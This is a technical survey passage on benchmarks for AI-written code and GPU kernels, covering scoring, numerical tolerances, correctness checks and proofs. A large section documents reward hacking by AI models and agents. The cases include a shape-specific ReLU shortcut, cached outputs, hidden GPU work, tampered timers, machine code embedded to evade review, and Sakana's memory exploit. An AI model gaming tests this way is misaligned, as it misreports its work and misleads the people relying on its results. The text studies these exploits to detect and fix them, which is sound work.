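When the benchmark appeared in May 2025, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks in one attempt. The strongest, Claude 4, wrote correct code for 70% of them, so most of its failures came from code that was not fast enough. Poor planning explained only part of the failure, because o4-mini still succeeded on only 5.7% of the tasks when Shetty and colleagues gave it written plans based on the experts' changes.

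Scores have risen quickly since then. In late 2025, GSO (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. More recent results come from AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which a Stanford group maintains. The words in brackets are settings for how long the model reasons.

| Model | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 40.2% |
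| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% |

With about 100 tasks, each of the top scores has a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points, so the first three models are too close to rank. Some scores seem to leave out tasks without a recorded result, since 42.4% matches 42 successes out of 99 tasks but no whole number out of 102. The reasoning setting makes a difference of about 9 points for the two models that appear twice. The list includes no model newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the best current systems may well do better.

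Cheating could inflate these figures. Shetty and Jain (2025) estimate that 18% of the attempts by recent models passed the correctness tests by exploiting them. The 95% threshold filters out many of these attempts, because crude tricks rarely make code as fast as an expert's. GSO's leaderboard also has a second score that penalizes the cheating its detector finds. AIMS Lab doesn't specify which score it uses.

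An expert's version is also an inconsistent standard. Developers often stop when the code is fast enough, or accept a slower solution that is easier to maintain, so reaching 95% of the expert's speed can be easy on one task and very hard on another. The experts' changes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Shetty and colleagues point out that memorization can't explain a result much faster than the expert's. But a model that copied the expert's change would still succeed, because its code would run at about 100% of the expert's speed.

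SWE-fficiency uses a continuous score instead of a threshold. Its 498 tasks come from nine Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and SciPy. The model receives a complete project and a realistic workload to speed up, and the model's changes must pass the same unit tests as an expert's changes. The score is the model's speedup divided by the expert's, so a score above 1 means the model's code is faster than the expert's.

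LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, which collects published scores, listed only one result in June 2026, a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3 that nobody had independently verified. The score for a task is the model's speedup divided by the expert's, so unchanged code, which has a speedup of 1x, scores 0.17 if the expert reached 6x and 0.5 if the expert reached 2x. A score of 0.348 therefore doesn't mean that the model achieved a third of the expert's improvement. It would mean a speedup of 2.1x on the first task, but slower code than the original on the second. This makes the score hard to interpret without the experts' speedups.

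### The hardware's limit

New code can also be compared with the hardware's speed limit, because that limit doesn't depend on anyone's skill, as an expert's version does. SOL-ExecBench, by Lin and colleagues, contains 235 tasks from 124 AI models and calculates such a limit for NVIDIA's B200. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for the highest speed a chip allows.

Their tool, SOLAR, runs the PyTorch reference once and records each operation and the shapes of its inputs. It then translates the operations into a notation that lets it count the arithmetic and the data. For an operation it hasn't handled before, a language model writes the translation, and SOLAR checks it against PyTorch's output. Finally, SOLAR uses the roofline model to calculate the shortest possible runtime from these counts, as KernelBench v0.1 does to spot impossible speedups.

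SOLAR counts bytes as if one perfectly fused kernel did everything, so intermediate results never go to main memory. It can raise the byte count when the data is too large to keep on the chip for reuse.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a step from Jamba, a language model, that multiplies two matrices and adds a third. A fused kernel has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, so its 0.06 milliseconds is the limit for the whole step.

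The benchmark's score combines this limit with a baseline:

score = (baseline runtime − limit) / ((new runtime − limit) + (baseline runtime − limit))

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Incorrect kernels score 0, and the overall result is the ordinary average over all tasks. If the baseline for the Jamba step took 0.12 milliseconds, a made-up figure, kernels would score as follows:

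| New runtime (ms) | Speedup over baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.5x | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 1x | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 1.33x | 0.67 |
| 0.075 | 1.6x | 0.80 |
| 0.06 | 2x | 1.00 |

A speedup of 1.6x is a very good result on this task, but it might be poor on a task with more room for improvement. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the speedup of programs written by their own AI agents over the PyTorch reference and the programs' distance from the hardware limit. Some programs ran ten times as fast as the reference but still took more than ten times as long as the limit.

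The score only partly solves this problem, because it still depends on the baseline. Suppose the limit is 1 millisecond, the new program takes 10 and the baseline takes 100. The program scores 0.92, even though it could still become ten times as fast. Lin and colleagues write that programs of this kind get about 0.5 to 0.7, which doesn't fit their formula if the PyTorch reference is the baseline. With a stronger baseline of 20 milliseconds, the same program would score 0.68.

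This is why it matters that the benchmark's official baselines are optimized programs rather than the PyTorch references. Lin and colleagues had several AI agents optimize each reference over multiple rounds, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and took the fastest valid program as the baseline. They keep these programs secret and plan to replace them as better ones appear. This will keep the test difficult, but scores from different releases won't be comparable unless someone recalculates them.

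The agents' programs had a median score of 0.732. The baseline here is the PyTorch reference, since a program used as its own baseline would score 0.5 by definition. Under the scoring formula, 0.732 means a program closed about 63% of the gap between the reference's runtime and the hardware limit.

The calculated limit can be wrong in both directions. It may be too optimistic, because a chip slows down from its peak rate when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. It can also be too pessimistic, because SOLAR uses only the shapes of the inputs, not their values. For a multiplication by a diagonal matrix, it could count all the multiplications by zero, and a kernel that skipped them might legitimately beat the calculated limit. Lin and colleagues therefore check both the calculation and the kernel when a kernel runs faster than its limit.

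## When does a faster program still count as correct?

A faster program can be correct without producing exactly the same numbers as the reference implementation. Computers round after nearly every operation, and faster code often does the operations in a different order, so its results can differ. Requiring an exact match, the simplest test of correctness, would therefore reject most good kernels.

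### Why correct outputs differ

FP32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

GPU code routinely changes the order of additions. To add up a million numbers quickly, thousands of threads each add a share of them and then combine their partial sums. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), which presents a tool for proving that two kernels compute the same function, names this reordering as a source of small differences between optimized kernels and their references. In some kernels, the order depends on which thread finishes first, so the same program can give slightly different results from one run to the next.

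Rounding errors can make a correct algorithm's results differ widely from the reference. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, tested a textbook kernel that adds products from left to right. On a KernelBench task in which each output is the sum of about a million products, its results differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. When they switched to Kahan summation, which records the rounding error of each addition and corrects the next one by it, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

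They describe the outputs on this task as "of order one", but rounding could hardly produce an error of 53.5 in numbers that small. If the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, as in other KernelBench tasks, each output is about 262,000 and the error is about one part in 5,000.

### The tolerance rule

Most harnesses for GPU kernels use the rule in PyTorch's `allclose` function. An output entry a passes against the reference entry b if

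|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

Here atol is a fixed allowance, and rtol is an allowance in proportion to the size of the correct value. Every entry has to pass. Benchmarks often set both to the same number, which allows these differences:

| Correct value | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,000 | 2,620 | 262 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0000025 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

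For large values, the relative part sets nearly all of the allowed error. If the matrix-vector outputs are about 262,000, an error of 53.5 passes at a tolerance of 0.001 and fails at 0.0001. For values near zero, only the absolute part matters. Without it, a result of 0.00000001 would fail whenever the correct value is exactly zero. But it also keeps the check from detecting errors in outputs much smaller than atol.

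In version 0.1 of KernelBench, a kernel that fills the output with zeros passes the softmax task because every correct output is smaller than the tolerance of 0.0001. Softmax replaces each number x in a row with eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over the row. The task's rows have 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1, so each eˣ lies between 1 and 2.72, and the sum is at least 393,216. No output can exceed 2.72 / 393,216, or about 0.000007. Martínez and Sorensen also got KernelBench to accept a kernel that skips half of the output and another that stores every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, where the correct values are larger, these two kernels were off by 0.00077 and 0.00065, which the check would have caught.

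### Tolerance and speed

The first release of KernelBench set both tolerances to 0.01, which is loose enough to admit less precise number formats. A kernel could convert FP32 inputs to BF16, for example, and would often still pass. Zhang and colleagues allow 0.001 for FP32 kernels and 0.01 for BF16 kernels.

Martínez and Sorensen found that tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 also matters. They reran five generated Triton kernels for matrix multiplication, and all five passed at 0.001 but failed at 0.0001. On recent NVIDIA cards, Triton's multiplication command converts FP32 inputs to the less precise TF32 format by default. When the kernels kept full FP32 precision, all five passed at 0.0001 but ran significantly slower. On a large matrix multiplication, the choice of tolerance can therefore decide whether most of a speedup counts.

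Zhang and colleagues justify 0.001 by how rounding errors add up. Suppose each addition is off by a relative error of about ε, up or down at random. Many of the errors cancel out, so after N additions the total error grows like ε√N, much more slowly than εN. They take ε as 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ and N as a million:

1.19 × 10⁻⁷ × √1,000,000 ≈ 0.00012

They estimate that the error can approach 0.0006 when a kernel computes several such sums in a row, with functions such as exponentials in between. They conclude that a tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict for kernels that add in a valid but different order.

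Their ε is twice as large as it should be, since the largest relative rounding error in FP32 is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷. With that value, the estimated error for a single sum of a million numbers is about 0.00006, which is within a tolerance of 0.0001. The error for the longer chain is about 0.0003, which exceeds it. The argument for a tolerance of 0.001 still holds, but by a smaller margin. A better argument may be that kernels are timed against a baseline that uses TF32, so it would be unfair to fail them for using it too.

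Zhang and colleagues also scored the seven models at the stricter tolerance. On Level 1, the average speedup over solved tasks rose for nearly every model:

| Model | Solved at 0.001 | Speedup | Solved at 0.0001 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90x | 83% | 1.25x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85x | 83% | 0.85x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 0.58x | 80% | 0.70x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 0.55x | 75% | 0.58x |
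| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46x | 71% | 0.85x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32x | 72% | 0.64x |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 0.29x | 73% | 0.57x |

The average rose because it covers only the remaining tasks, and the stricter check removed tasks on which the kernels were slow. The kernels themselves did not get faster. If GPT-5.5's kernels for the other 83 tasks stayed the same, the 16 lost tasks must have averaged about 0.16x. Zhang and colleagues say that the lost tasks are mostly memory-bound ones with large sums, such as LayerNorm and softmax. With an average that low, some were probably matrix products running in ordinary FP32 against the TF32 baseline.

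GPT-5.5's speedup hardly changed on Levels 2 and 3. But at a tolerance of 0.0001, GPT-5.5 reaches 1x on Level 1, so the finding that no model reaches 1x on any level depends on the tolerance. The fast_p score doesn't have this problem, because a stricter tolerance can only lower it.

### Hidden input distributions

A tolerance only says how close the outputs must be on the inputs that the harness tries. KernelBench's inputs mostly come from `torch.rand`, which draws numbers between 0 and 1, so they are small and never negative. Zhang and colleagues rerun each kernel on four versions of these inputs and reject it if it fails on any of them:

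| Inputs | What the test is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow in exponentials, rounding errors that grow with the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow in logarithms, division by a tiny variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that works only for positive numbers |

Zeros stay zero, so a triangular matrix remains triangular. The harness times the kernels only on the unchanged inputs, which keeps the runtimes comparable with ordinary KernelBench results.

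These tests caught a faulty kernel on 35 tasks, 26 of them on Level 1. The tests alone affected 11.6% of all 250 tasks, and both the tests and the switch to TF32 affected another 2.4%. Negated inputs caught the most failures, mainly kernels like GPT-5.5's ReLU, which returned its input unchanged.

Rescaling the inputs does not fix a tolerance that is too loose for the task. In the softmax task, tripling the inputs raises the largest possible output to about 0.00005, still far below the tolerance of 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass all four tests on a matrix of that size.

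### A variance formula that fails

One of the failures on rescaled inputs comes from a formula that is correct on paper. GroupNorm, a common step in neural networks, splits numbers into groups, subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The variance can be written in two ways:

variance = E[(X − mean)²] = E[X²] − E[X]²

where E is the average over the group. The first form needs the mean before it can start, so the kernel goes through the data twice. The second can collect the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares in a single pass, which saves memory traffic if the group is too large to keep on the chip.

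For the group 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both forms give a variance of 0.107. For 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001, the correct variance is 0.667, but the second form gives zero. It subtracts E[X]², which is 100,000,000, from E[X²], which is 100,000,000.667, and FP32 rounds both to the same number. GroupNorm adds a small constant, typically 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the kernel would turn 10,001 into about 316 instead of the correct 1.22.

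GPT-5.5 used the second form on a Level 2 task. The error stayed below 0.0001 on ordinary inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large and 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size. The error depends on how large the mean is compared with the spread. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the size of the numbers, but size alone can't explain it, because multiplying every number in a group by three multiplies both terms by nine and leaves the relative error about the same. In this task, the numbers go through a nonlinear function and a fixed addition before GroupNorm, so rescaling the inputs can change the ratio of mean to spread.

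The two-pass formula avoids the problem, and so does Welford's algorithm, which updates the mean and variance together as it reads each number. According to Zhang and colleagues, models keep choosing the unstable formula because it needs fewer passes. GPT-5.5's kernel for the BF16 task with the 1.70x speedup also uses the unstable formula. In that task, an earlier step limits all values to between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is ten times looser.

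### How many accepted kernels are wrong?

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to write additional test cases for KernelBench, then checked the cases by hand. They found that the benchmark overstates the share of correct kernels by 31%, a figure that Zhang and colleagues note is for Level 1. If the 31% is relative, a reported share of 80% would correspond to a true share of about 61%. If it is in percentage points, the true share would be 49%.

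Zhu and colleagues criticize some tasks whose output barely depends on the input. One computes relu(x − 2), which is zero for every x between 0 and 1. They also point out that KernelBench never varies the shape of the inputs or their layout in memory. A kernel that assumes rows are stored back to back will fail on a matrix with gaps between rows, such as a slice of a larger matrix.

Averaging can hide mistakes even when the output does depend on the inputs. One Level 1 task computes a hinge loss. It multiplies each prediction in a 32,768 by 32,768 table by the target for its column, then averages the results into a single number. Kimi K2.6's kernel used one target per row instead. Since all the numbers are random, the average of about a billion entries comes out almost the same, and the kernel passed all four hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified with a speedup of 8.3x. The mistake probably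 didn't make the kernel fast, because a kernel with the right targets would do about the same amount of work.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports an even higher error rate for a public collection of machine-generated kernels that had already passed their original harness. It counts 39.5% of them as broken in ways that no error tolerance would allow. The faults it looks for include returning an ordinary number where the reference returns infinity or "not a number", giving different answers on each run, and failing on another input shape. As evidence that its checker is not simply too strict, the paper reports that the checker gave the same verdict as KernelBench's own correctness code in 98.5% of cases, and that a manual review of disputed kernels supported the result.

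A stronger test can also use a more accurate reference. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) varies the shapes and number formats and compares each kernel with a 64-bit version of the calculation. When a kernel and PyTorch differ, the 64-bit result shows which is more accurate, whereas the usual check always counts the difference as the kernel's error. The method caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and passed the 15 correct ones. The set was small and built for the purpose, so this is weak evidence of how often the method would miss faults in practice.

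### robust-kbench

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel with several input configurations and several sets of starting weights, so that a kernel can't depend on one particular set. It also includes backward passes, the calculations that a network needs for training. When the paper's system first translates a PyTorch operation into CUDA, the output must match PyTorch's to within 0.00001, a tolerance a hundred times stricter than KernelBench-Verified's.

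Because compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, language models check the code first. Three prompts look for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and their verdicts were right for 82%, 80% and 73% of kernels, respectively. These percentages are rough because each prompt was tuned on only 30 kernels, half of them faulty. Each round of the search generates eight kernels and runs the four with the best verdicts on the GPU. For forward passes, this raised the share of tested kernels that worked from 55–70% to 80–85%. The models can save GPU time, but they can't replace the GPU test because more than a quarter of the numerical verdicts were wrong.

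Lange and colleagues also removed tasks from the original KernelBench if their outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero, if their outputs barely changed with the inputs, or if Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged their PyTorch code inefficient. Without these tasks, the average speedup of the team's kernels on Levels 1 and 2 fell from 3.13x to 1.49x.

That drop overstates how much of the gain was fake. The filter removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them only because the PyTorch code was inefficient. These include GELU, where fusion gives a real gain, and the product `torch.diag(A) @ B`, where their kernel was 51 times as fast as PyTorch because it skips the multiplications by zero. That kernel is correct for every input, though the baseline may have been too easy to beat.

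### Tasks with a constant answer

On a few tasks, a program can skip the computation and still be correct. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks on KernelBench Level 2 whose output is always zero. One replaces positive numbers with zero and then does the same to negative numbers. Another reduces each row to its maximum, then subtracts the mean of that single value, which is the value itself. The third applies GroupNorm and then takes the mean, which GroupNorm has already made zero.

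GPT-5.5 noticed this on all three tasks and returned zeros, for speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. No choice of inputs can catch such a kernel, because its output is correct. The GroupNorm task is a partial exception, because in a trained network GroupNorm also rescales and shifts each channel, and the mean would then usually not be zero. Zhang and colleagues left the three tasks out because including them would have raised GPT-5.5's average on Level 2 from 0.85x to about 0.98x. They found the tasks by running every PyTorch reference with three random seeds on all four kinds of input and looking for outputs that never changed.

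They kept three other tasks on which the best kernels were more than ten times as fast as PyTorch. One of these takes an average and then averages the single resulting number, and simple algebra removes most of the calculation. The output still depends on the input, so the kernel has to compute something.

Lange and colleagues are stricter, and list as cheating a kernel that their system wrote for a task applying softmax to a single number. The result is always 1, so the system built that value into the kernel and recorded a speedup of 124x. But the kernel's output is correct for the task as written, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the task.

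### Shapes and values

A kernel can be correct on every input of the tested size but wrong at every other size. People disagree about whether that counts as a fault.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the shapes fixed. In their example, a GPT-5.5 kernel that loops over exactly 64 channels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Because the number is set before compilation, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers, the processor's fastest memory. Hand-written kernels gain much of their speed this way, and KernelBench's fixed shapes encourage this.

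Zhang and colleagues argue that relying on input values is different, because users of a ReLU can't guarantee that its inputs will be positive. They add that tests with new shapes would have missed GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, because the code used it only at the tested shape and ran a proper kernel for other shapes.

Others want tests to vary the shapes too. Martínez and Sorensen object that KernelBench tests its first task, square matrix multiplication, at only one size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* treats kernels that fail on other shapes as faulty, since a wrong assumption about block sizes often shows up only when the input size isn't a multiple of the block size. Lange and colleagues found that new shapes can also reduce speed. Their kernels for LayerNorm and a small linear layer lost performance, while those for a ResNet block, part of an image classifier, kept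 their gains.

Much of this dispute comes from tasks that don't specify what a kernel may assume. The prompt includes the code that generates the inputs, which reveals both their sizes and their range of values, but it doesn't specify that the model may rely on the sizes and not the range. It also matters in practice whether a kernel rejects other sizes or silently returns wrong results. GPT-5.5's 64-channel kernel would silently ignore half the channels if given 128. A check at the start of the program would add almost no runtime and make the specialization safe.

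### What proofs add

No number of tests can rule out a kernel that fails only when one particular value appears in the input. Tests can also miss a data race, in which two threads use the same memory location in no fixed order, so the result depends on their timing. One of the faulty softmax kernels that KernelBench accepted had such a race.

A formal proof covers all inputs. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language that requires a proof that each kernel is correct before generating CUDA code. With a human reviewing their work, the agents completed all 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks. Every kernel comes with a proof that it has no data races or memory errors.

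The proofs differ in what they guarantee about the output. For 14 tasks, such as ReLU, they guarantee exactly the right floating-point result. For the other 86, they show only that the kernel would be right if computers didn't round. They put no limit on the rounding error for these kernels, so the left-to-right sum that was off by 53.5 and the Kahan sum that was off by 0.03 satisfy the same specification. These kernels would still need a tolerance test. Someone also has to check that the specification describes the intended calculation. Martínez and Sorensen concede that most of their kernels could be faster.

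*LARK* (2026) instead takes finished kernels and proves that they match the PyTorch reference, again under exact arithmetic. It verified nine of ten kernels sampled from popular software for running language models and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) aims to account for rounding as well, by reasoning about the floating-point values themselves.

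According to *RESOLVE* (2026), verifying heavily optimized kernels directly is impractical because GPU features change faster than the mathematical models of them. RESOLVE therefore combines tests and proofs. One set of tests looks for errors in how the threads interact. AI agents then translate simplified versions of the kernel and the reference into Kuiper and prove that both translations meet the same specification. To check each translation, RESOLVE tests whether its output matches the simplified program's output bit for bit. Exact equality is a reasonable requirement because a faithful translation can do the same operations in the same order, in which case even a difference in the last digit points to a mistake.

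## How can a program score a speedup without doing the work?

Most benchmarks judge a program by a few tests and a timer rather than a proof of correctness, and a program can pass the tests quickly without doing the calculation. Raising the score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Every case relies on a difference between what the harness measures and what the benchmark's designers want to know, so it can be treated as a measurement error that has a cause and can be fixed.

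### A ReLU that does nothing

KernelBench's ReLU task takes a 4,096 by 393,216 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed the original check and scored 374x, the highest speedup Zhang and colleagues saw on the benchmark.

No real ReLU kernel could be that fast. An H200 needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to read and write 1.6 billion numbers, so for a 374x speedup to be real, PyTorch would have to take at least a second. It takes only about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100. The test was weak because every input was positive. The hidden test fixed this by negating the inputs, and the program's output was then wrong by up to 1.0.

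The program took the shortcut only if the input had the exact shape used in the test, and ran a working ReLU kernel for any other shape. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate and argue that the model included the working kernel to pass any check that used other shapes.

The working kernel rules out a misunderstanding of ReLU, but it doesn't establish a motive. The prompt gave the inputs' range, and the model may have treated that range as part of the task. The speedup is false either way, because the program checks the wrong property and would give wrong results, without warning, for a matrix of the same shape with some negative entries.

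### Weaknesses in the harness

The ReLU program exploited the test data. Others exploit the code that runs and times them. Lin and colleagues met many of these when they had AI agents write the baselines for SOL-ExecBench, and their checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions. They sort the tricks into three classes:

| Class | Weakness in the test | False result | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
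| Hidden work | The timer covers only one queue of GPU work | Work done elsewhere doesn't count | Ban extra queues, monitor the number of threads, wait for all work to finish |
| Reused outputs | Every timed run repeats the same calculation | The program computes once and then returns a stored answer | Copy the inputs to new addresses for each run, check several random inputs |
| Altered environment | The program can change the code that measures it | The reported time isn't the real one | Verify the timing functions before and after, isolate each submission in its own process |

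Some of these false results could arise by accident, such as one in which an agent used a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernel launches. The kernel ran during the recording and filled the output with correct numbers, but it wasn't recorded. The timed replays therefore did nothing and took almost no time, while the correct output from the first pass was still in memory.

In another case, the program returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the harness compared it with the correct answer, after timing had ended. The harness now accepts only ordinary tensors that already hold their values.

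Lin and colleagues also count lowering the precision as altering the environment, for example by computing in 16 bits and converting the result back to 32. They permit it if the result meets a tight tolerance, so this is a question of correctness.

The defences have drawbacks. Without extra queues, a submission may be unable to reproduce everything the baseline does, although Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little for large kernels. The harness also relies on PyTorch's memory manager, which can hold on to freed memory. This puts kernels written outside PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

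Automatic checks can't cover every trick, so a language model also reads each submission before it runs. Some agents got around source review by embedding compiled machine code as text. Lin and colleagues therefore also have a person review programs that might become baselines.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside the full software framework that would use it, and runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. The paper claims this design counters all three classes. It should also make the measured time more relevant, because the kernel has to work alongside the rest of the program.

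### Reused inputs and a 1,000x speedup

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (August 2026), Luo, Li and colleagues had teams of AI agents optimize three kernels from FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark of operations that language models use to answer users. One kernel was a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few specialised subnetworks. In some early runs, reused outputs produced false speedups of more than 1,000x on this layer.

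The harness passed the same tensors to the kernel in every run. An agent added a cache that checked for those tensors, so the kernel computed the correct output once and returned the stored copy in later runs. In real use, the inputs would keep changing and the cache would save no time.

Luo and colleagues responded by adding rules to every agent's prompt. The rules forbid recognising inputs, reusing buffers across runs and taking shortcuts that work only on particular samples. If a cache would also be useful in practice, the agent must report separate times with and without stored results. Under these rules, the speedup over PyTorch was 92.68x.

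A prompt rule works only if the agent follows it, and Luo and colleagues did not read the generated kernels themselves. Giving each run fresh copies of the inputs enforces the rule directly. The official evaluation of a kernel-writing contest does provide some outside support for the final kernel, which ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer, an existing kernel library. Luo and colleagues' own figures imply that it was 1.97 times as fast.

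A speedup above 1,000x can be legitimate. The same study reports an average of 1,101x on another kernel, which scores every token and selects the 2,048 highest. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, all of them qualify, so the agents' kernel can validly skip the scoring, which the PyTorch reference still does. This applies to 69 of the 128 test cases, where speedups ranged from 477x to 5,366x. On the longer texts, they ranged from 107x to 756x. The average therefore depends as much on the reference and the mix of test cases as on the kernel. A runtime below the hardware's minimum is a better warning sign than any fixed speedup.

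### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known false speedups come from the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. Sakana AI claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025), but outside analysts could not verify the gains.

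The company soon published a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces under the date 22 February. The company wrote that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which allowed it to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It thanked readers who had tested the kernels, including @main_horse. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared the result to a student marking their own homework.

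Generated code could interfere with its own correctness check through memory. Zhu and colleagues, who audited KernelBench later that year, warned that correct answers might also leak to a kernel through memory. The general fix is to keep the answers and the checking code where the kernel can't access them.

In September 2025, Lange and the same five colleagues at Sakana AI published robust-kbench. They report that some of their kernels reached fake speedups of 50x to 120x by exploiting loopholes in KernelBench. Many of the loopholes lay in badly designed tasks and narrow tests, so robust-kbench addresses a wider problem than the memory exploit of February. It tests each kernel on more inputs and starting weights, estimates the runtime in several ways, and uses profilers to show what the GPU actually did.

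The AI CUDA Engineer's archive of about 30,000 kernels has remained in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own agents with the archive on 59 tasks. For each task, a reviewer inspects the fastest kernel that the archive lists as correct. If the kernel games the test or only calls PyTorch, the reviewer rejects it and inspects the next fastest. This review can expose suspicious code, but it can't correct wrong measurements, because the comparison uses Sakana AI's published speedups without rerunning the kernels.

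### What remains after the repairs

Zhang and colleagues checked how much reward hacking remained after their own fixes, which were the TF32 baseline and the hidden tests. They gave two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the source code of 453 kernels that passed and still beat PyTorch, and asked each judge whether the kernel did the required calculation.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged the kernel | 6 |
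| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the six by hand. They cleared two because these only fixed a loop length to match the task's shape. They confirmed the other four, or 0.9% of the 453, as hacks.

The four are much less blatant than the ReLU program. One is the hinge loss kernel that uses the wrong targets, which looks more like a mistake than a trick. Another replaces the random starting state of a recurrent network with zeros. The starting state hardly affects the output after 512 steps, and the change made the program only 2% faster. A third assumes that a vector made of 32 parts, each scaled to length 1, has length √32, which is true unless one of the parts is zero.

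The fourth may not deserve the label. It computes running products along each row of a matrix, stops when a product reaches exactly zero, and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the result is wrong only if a later entry is infinite or not a number. If the products never reach zero, the loop continues, so the kernel does not fail on such inputs, contrary to Claude Sonnet 4.6's assessment. The 4.3x speedup is still misleading, because the running products of random numbers between 0 and 1 reach zero within about 150 of the 32,768 entries. On data without this property, the kernel would have to compute far more products.

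The audit also misses some errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the eight kernels only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebra, but the kernels' outputs happen to fall within the tolerance. Adding them to the confirmed four gives 12 faulty kernels, or 2.6%. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged mostly mishandle special cases, such as NaN (not-a-number) inputs. Counting those as well would give 46, or 10%.

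Nobody reviewed the other 405 by hand, so the number of hacks that both judges missed is unknown. Both judges had also written some of the kernels under review. The audit covers only five of the seven models, and the models' fast_1 scores imply that about 770 kernels in total beat PyTorch. A judge that only reads source code may miss faults that arise between the kernel and the harness, such as the empty CUDA graph.

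To repair the four confirmed cases, Zhang and colleagues removed the input generator and the exact sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None contained the old shortcut. The test was small, and the method would be hard to apply everywhere because someone has to write a description of the inputs for each task and the model can no longer tune its kernel to the exact shape.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass those tests without fixing the fault. They suggest having a language model read each finished kernel and invent inputs that might break it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* withholds a set of realistic tasks from agents while they optimize a score that is easier to compute. The withheld tasks show when an agent has raised that score without doing better on realistic work.

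### Keeping shortcuts out of training

A false speedup does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because training makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that produced it. Baronio and colleagues saw this in early experiments with a small model, which often copied the PyTorch code or called it instead of writing a kernel.

Baronio and colleagues explain that training compares each attempt with the others on the same task. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are honest but fail, and score 0. The last one calls PyTorch, runs exactly as fast as the baseline, and scores 0.3 for correctness plus 1 for speed. The average is 0.08, so the attempt that calls PyTorch is 1.22 above average and each honest attempt is 0.08 below it, and the model learns to call PyTorch. They switched to a stronger model, which could solve more tasks honestly, and gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's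 functional operators.

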